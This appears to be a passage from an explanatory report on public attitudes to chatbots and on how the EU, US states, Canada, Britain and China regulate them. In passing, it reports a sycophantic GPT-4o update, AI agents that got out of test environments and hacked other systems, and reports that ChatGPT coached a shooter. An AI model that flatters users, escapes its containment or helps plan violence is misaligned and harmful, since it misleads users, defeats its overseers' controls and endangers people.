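Concern jumped when fewer than a fifth of adults had tried ChatGPT, so most of the newly concerned can't have become so by using it. Concern has barely changed since, though use has more than doubled. Other surveys show attitudes worsening. The share of Americans who see more harm than good in AI rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, after two years of improving attitudes, and Gallup (2026) found the shift strongest among young adults. In Britain, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, according to Ipsos.

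None of these trends is based on following the same people over time, so comparing one year's users with the next year's can be badly misleading. Suppose that 52 of 100 people are worried, and that the number who use chatbots rises from 33 to 49 over two years. The usage figures match Pew's surveys, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Users | Worried users | Non-users | Worried non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
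| First survey | 33 | 12 (36%) | 67 | 40 (60%) |
| Second survey | 49 | 20 (41%) | 51 | 32 (63%) |

The share of worried people rose among both users and non-users, although nobody changed their mind. Sixteen non-users, eight of them worried, started using chatbots. Worry was more common among them than among existing users but less common than among the remaining non-users, so their move raised both percentages. A pollster might mistake this for users becoming more worried about AI.

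Conversely, the figure could stay at 52% while many people became worried and as many others relaxed. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could compare the same people's answers before and after they first used a chatbot. This comparison would not fully isolate the effect of use, because a new job or a news story might change both habits and opinions. For now, the figures are consistent with a public that finds chatbots increasingly useful and remains worried about AI, but they don't show that use caused either.

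### What people do when the model changes

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that, in their personal lives, 21% of Americans used AI daily in November 2025, up from 14% in April, and 38% never used it, down from 51%. This growth is weak evidence that people accept how a company handles their conversations. Those who keep using AI presumably get something from it, but they may use a product they distrust because it is convenient or because their colleagues use it.

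OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained, some describing the loss of a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, so lack of warning can't have been the only grievance.

Before the second withdrawal, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. Free users could no longer choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI counted them, the share was higher among users who could. The protesters were nonetheless a small, self-selected group, and ChatGPT's total use kept growing. Their protests show that some users expect a chat model's personality to last, but they don't measure how common that expectation is.

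It is also unclear whether users who asked for GPT-4o back wanted stability or that particular model. OpenAI said they liked its warmth and conversational style. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o for sycophancy, and experiments have found that people prefer flattering answers even when the advice is worse. Users who wanted to keep a familiar personality would object to most sudden changes, while those who wanted warmth might welcome an even warmer model. A survey could separate the two by asking users whether they would accept a noticeable personality change that made the answers more accurate.

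## How governments have responded

Governments began to restrict chat models before most people had tried one. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation (Digital Policy Alert, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*). The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. OpenAI restored access about a month later, after explaining more clearly how it used personal data, giving people a way to object and adding an age check.

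### A quick block and a slow fine

Italy had no law on chatbots, so the Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million. The law firm ADVANT Nctm lists the alleged breaches: OpenAI had not notified the authority of the data leak, had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy, did not verify users' ages, and had not run a publicity campaign the Garante had ordered. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy for the period.

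A Rome court suspended the Garante's decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI had raised ten objections, but the court considered only the first, which concerned jurisdiction. As PPC Land points out, the ruling therefore did not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base in March 2023, but by the time the Garante decided the case in November 2024, an Irish subsidiary was responsible for European users.

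The emergency order changed the product within weeks, while the fine took 19 months to impose and was no longer in force 16 months later. The Garante has also acted against Replika, a much smaller companion chatbot service. It blocked Replika in February 2023 and fined its maker €5 million in 2025.

### The rules in December 2026

The GDPR covers personal data in general. The rules in the table either concern AI directly or apply to chat models because of what the models do. Where a rule has two maximum penalties, the larger applies.

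| Rule | Who it covers | Main monitoring or reporting duty | Maximum penalty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | developers, with extra duties for the most powerful models | assess serious risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, top tier | platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | risk assessments, independent audits, data for researchers | 6% of worldwide turnover | ChatGPT must comply by January 2027 |
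| California's SB 243 | companion chatbots of any size | crisis protocol and a yearly count of crisis referrals | users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation | in force since January 2026 |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | chatbots above a user number that the government has yet to set | crisis intervention and a public safety plan | 3% of worldwide revenue or C$10 million, and more for defying an order | in committee |
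| UK Online Safety Act | chatbots that search the web or let users share content | assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million | the government is consulting on wider coverage |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | services offered to the public in mainland China | stop illegal output and report it, along with users who break the law | set by other laws | in force since August 2023 |

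### Europe: the model and the search engine

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by intended use, such as screening job applicants, but a chat model has no single intended use. The member states had begun writing rules for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT existed. On December 6, 2022, six days after its release, they adopted a common position that included some of these rules. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 by adding duties specifically for generative models. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, so ChatGPT seems to have strengthened an idea already in the draft.

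Developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. A model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A death counts as a serious incident if the system led to it directly or indirectly. Companies may therefore dispute whether they must report a suicide that followed months of chatting, for the same reasons that causation is hard to prove in court.

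These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not evaluate the models itself, restrict their access to the market or fine their developers until August 2, 2026. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within the month. The investigations would concern AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, not conversations with consumers.

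An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. That changes little for ordinary chats, because those duties cover uses such as hiring, education and policing. Since December 2, 2026, the same law has also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The ban matters for chat models that can edit pictures, because users of xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale in January 2026.

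The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the act. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the risks that OpenAI must now assess and reduce, including harm to minors and to users' mental well-being.

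According to OpenAI's notices, ChatGPT's search function grew from 11.2 million monthly EU users in the six months to October 2024 to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025, which put it over the threshold. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives the latest figure as 159.1 million, three and a half times the threshold.

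These figures count only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. If ChatGPT had as many users but never searched the web, the Commission could not have designated it as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine call ChatGPT a hybrid and note that it isn't clear how far the duties apply to ordinary chat. One argument is that the chat function is a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. If the Commission accepts this, approved researchers could ask OpenAI for data on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, which outsiders have so far had to test with simulated users. If it doesn't, researchers may get data mainly on which websites ChatGPT cites.

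### The United States: state laws and federal questions

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, was among the first laws on companion chatbots. It covers any system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and video game characters that discuss only the game. A general assistant like ChatGPT probably fits the definition because it can sustain such a relationship, even if most people use it for homework and emails.

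An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Like the companies' own counts, that number can rise because detection changes, and operators don't have to report the cases they missed.

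New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and imposes similar crisis and reminder duties. Other states have followed, and PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes them as filling a vacuum left by Congress. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026).

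In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell parents. Anthropic did not receive an order. The FTC can demand this information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, and the orders do not impose safety requirements. An earlier FTC study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024, and at that pace a report on chatbots would appear in 2029.

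Congress has moved closer to a national law but has not agreed on one. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out a duty of care, a general obligation to protect users from foreseeable harm, which some senators consider essential. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a competing Senate measure. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that in August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

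### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

Canada's government introduced its Safe Social Media Act on June 10, 2026, four months after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge. The bill (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) has a separate division on chatbots. Its definition of a chatbot shares the phrase "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" with California's, which suggests that legislators borrow from one another as well as react to events at home.

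The government would set the number of users above which a chatbot is regulated, and could also regulate a smaller one that poses a significant risk. Operators would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot encourages suicide or violence, poses as a human or a licensed professional, or manipulates users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people.

The most demanding duty applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them talk to a human. A list of phone numbers at the end of a normal reply might not be enough. With the illustrative self-harm detector described earlier, 88 of every 100 interruptions would be unnecessary. Unnecessary interruptions are tolerable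 if they are brief, but users whose chats are repeatedly interrupted may learn to avoid the subject.

Operators would also have to publish a digital safety plan with their risk assessments, their indicators of success, the staff they assign to safety and the number of user complaints. A new Digital Safety Commission could order them to give accredited researchers access to some of the data behind the plan, but the list of available data does not include conversations. Researchers would still depend on the companies to answer the field's most important questions, such as how often a detector misses someone in danger.

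The bill's best-known measure would keep under-16s off each social media service until that service satisfies the commission that its safeguards are adequate. The measure does not apply to chatbots, so a 14-year-old kept off Instagram could still use ChatGPT.

British Columbia's attorney general said the legislation couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). A parliamentary committee is due to consider amendments in the new year. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the government's majority lets it decide which ones pass.

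### The gap in Britain's law, and China's early rules

Eight in ten UK children and two thirds of adults now use AI chatbots, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023, which Parliament designed mainly for social media and search engines. The Act covers chatbots that search the live web or let users share output with one another, but not chatbots that only generate their own answers for one person, even if both give the same advice about suicide.

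This gap became clear when Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that Grok had created, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Parliament has since given ministers the power to extend the Act, and DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) opened a consultation on December 8 about how to use that power. The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to bring regulations to Parliament later that year. The proposals concern illegal content, so they might not cover a chatbot that flatters a user into a delusion without encouraging anything illegal.

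China moved much earlier. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023, two weeks before Baidu opened Ernie Bot, China's best-known early rival to ChatGPT, to the general public. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In June 2025 China's internet regulator reported that a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, agents and other products.

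The regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. They would require a security assessment for any service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. When a user explicitly threatens suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. No other rule described here would bring a person into the chat. If the illustrative self-harm detector triggered these handovers, a product of ChatGPT's size would need tens of thousands of people to handle them.

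### When a company must report a threat

No US federal law requires a chatbot company to tell the police that a user seems to be planning a murder. Federal law permits communications providers to disclose messages when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want a court to rule that the general law of negligence imposes a duty to report such users.

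The exception is child sexual abuse material, which providers must report when they find it, though they don't have to search for it. A provider that knowingly fails to report it can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

EU law, as written, goes further. The DSA requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to promptly inform the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether a private exchange with a chat model counts as hosted information, and the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine. China's 2023 measures impose the broadest duty, requiring companies to act against users who do anything illegal with the service and to report them. Because Chinese law also punishes some political speech, this duty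 can apply to dissidents as well as fraudsters.

Canada's bill takes a middle course. The commission would issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Companies would have to publish how many notifications they made and to which agencies, and explain any criteria they use. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* notes that these provisions require companies to publish policies and statistics but not to act. If the bill had applied in June 2025, OpenAI could still have closed the shooter's account without notifying anyone.

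The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury, which seems considerably looser than OpenAI's test of an imminent and credible risk. Suppose reviewers have 30 cases that each carry a 40% chance of an attack and 300 that each carry a 4% chance. Reporting only the first group would alert the police to 12 dangerous people and 18 harmless ones. Reporting both groups would raise those numbers to 24 and 306. Either policy could be reasonable, but the bill doesn't require companies to publish the outcomes that would show which one they had adopted.

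### Whether mass adoption caused the response

A law can apply once a service reaches a certain number of users, follow a particular incident, or grow out of a bill that was already under way, so ChatGPT's growth to more than a billion users does not necessarily explain all these rules.

| Response | What already existed | Incident shortly before | Did a user number trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
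| Italy's block, March 2023 | the GDPR | the leak of chat titles | no |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | the AI Act proposal of 2021 | no single one | no, the main test is computing power |
| ChatGPT's status under the DSA | a law adopted in October 2022 | none needed | yes |
| California's SB 243 | no chatbot law | Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit | no |
| Canada's chatbot division | the Online Harms Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025 | Tumbler Ridge | not yet, as the government has still to set the number |
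| UK power over chatbots | the Online Safety Act | sexualised images made with Grok | no |
| China's 2023 measures | rules on synthetic media from November 2022 | no single one | no |

ChatGPT's user numbers had a direct legal effect only under the DSA, which allowed it to be designated for the top tier once it had 45 million search users in the EU. Legislators had set that threshold and the duties attached to it before ChatGPT's release, so its growth did not affect what the rules required.

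Canada offers the best evidence for the effect of an incident, because the government had tried to pass a similar law before. DLA Piper (2026) notes that parts of Bill C-34 resemble the earlier Online Harms Act. The earlier bill had no separate rules for chatbots, according to arcanistzed's *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, while Bill C-34 has a division on them that includes provisions on notifying the police. The minister responsible cited the Tumbler Ridge shooting when he defended the bill in committee, and Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety after reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). In the two years between the bills, however, chatbot use also grew, families sued over teenagers' deaths, and California passed its law. The shooting therefore probably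 explains the police provisions better than it explains the rest of the division.

Incidents are not independent of adoption, however. If n people use a product for a year and each has a small chance r of being involved in a case that shocks the country, then

chance of at least one such case = 1 − e^(−n × r)

Suppose r, the chance that any one user's case causes a scandal, is one in 500 million. The chance of at least one scandal is then 18% with 100 million users and 91% with 1.2 billion, even though the product is no more dangerous for any one user. Mass adoption can therefore make a scandal, and the law that follows it, almost inevitable.

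Several cases don't fit this explanation well. Italy blocked Replika before it blocked ChatGPT, though far fewer people used Replika. The deaths of Character.AI users did much to bring about the American laws on companion chatbots, but the service had roughly 20 million monthly users when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions. China wrote its rules before the public there could freely use a domestic chatbot, and OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in the country. Chinese officials were presumably acting on the adoption they expected.

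Regret over social media has also played a part. One witness told the Canadian committee that "twenty years of Big Tech's self regulation have failed", and many of the American bills reuse measures designed for social networks. Public worry explains the timing less well, because in the United States it jumped in 2023 and then stayed flat while most of these laws were taking shape.

The claim is therefore partly right, since without mass adoption there would be less law and legislators would have had less reason to hurry. But what the rules require depends far more on which bill happened to be available and which case was in the news than on the number of users.

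### Privacy under a duty to monitor

Canada's bill states that nothing in it requires an operator to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt a suicidal user unless software has detected the danger, and the operator can't know in advance which messages to check. In practice, the duty to interrupt requires automated analysis of every conversation.

The bill also exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not chats with chatbots. A teenager's message about wanting to die would be covered if they typed it to ChatGPT but not if they sent it to a friend on Instagram.

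Fines may push companies to do more than the law requires. An Epoch Times opinion article on the bill warns against making chatbot companies intermediaries between their users and the police. For a company with C$30 billion in revenue, the 3% penalty would be C$900 million. If ignoring a doubtful case carried even one chance in 100,000 of that penalty, the expected cost would be C$9,000, far more than a phone call costs. The company would therefore call the police, and the user would bear the consequences of a mistake.

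There are good replies to each of these points, though none removes the problem:

- Software can detect a crisis and respond within the conversation, without storing a record or showing it to anyone. The duty to interrupt is compatible with this, and the law could go further and forbid companies to keep the results.
- A chatbot is not a neutral carrier like a messaging service. The company's own product writes half of the conversation, so it is fair to hold the company responsible for that half.
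- A company can escape a penalty under the Canadian bill by proving that it took due care. Because the guidelines on calling the police are only recommendations, one missed case is unlikely to bring the maximum fine.
- OpenAI already scans conversations and reports users under criteria it has written itself. A law can limit that practice as well as demand it.

The last reply is the most persuasive, but only if the law sets limits. Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, writes that the digital-rights group OpenMedia asked Canadian MPs to build rights protections into the safety plans, make the new commission more independent and rethink the age checks. As introduced, the bill requires the commission to consider privacy when it writes rules, but it doesn't require companies to publish how many harmless people they reported.

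Rules for children raise a further privacy problem, because a company can't treat minors differently without estimating everyone's age. In the United States, Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, objects to a federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The objection in the title is about who decides how a child may use a chatbot. Parents disagree about this, and a default they can change would respect their choices better than a single rule, though it would not help children whose parents never look at the settings.

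### Rules that lag behind the product

ChatGPT's search function had passed the threshold for extra duties under the EU's Digital Services Act by September 2025, but those duties will apply only about 15 months later. In that time OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. Britain's Online Safety Act became law almost a year after ChatGPT's release, yet it left out chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share content with each other. Rules that describe a product in detail become outdated fastest. For example, California's three-hour reminder makes sense for a teenager typing in a chat window, but less for one who speaks to an assistant through earphones in short bursts all day.

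Legislators can instead write broad duties and leave the details to a regulator, who can revise them more quickly. Vermeulen and Lemoine see ChatGPT's designation as confirmation that the DSA can cover services that did not exist when it was drafted. Canada's bill relies heavily on this approach. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations, and calls implausible one MP's claim that settling them in the bill would have taken 1,500 pages. Companies can't prepare for unwritten rules, and Parliament can't judge their effect on privacy before it votes. Some questions, such as which design features protect children, depend on how products develop. But the government could have specified in the bill how many users bring a chatbot under the law, since that doesn't depend on how products develop.

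Ambrose, writing for a think tank whose funders include technology companies, fears a patchwork of state laws that copy age verification and bans from social media rules without protecting children. She recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The objection to a patchwork is strongest for design rules, since a company can't easily make a chatbot behave differently in each state. It is weaker for reporting duties, because a company that has counted its flags, referrals and mistakes for one state can send the same figures to the others. Those counts would also remain useful when the company changes its model, which is when a regulator most needs to know whether the new one behaves worse.
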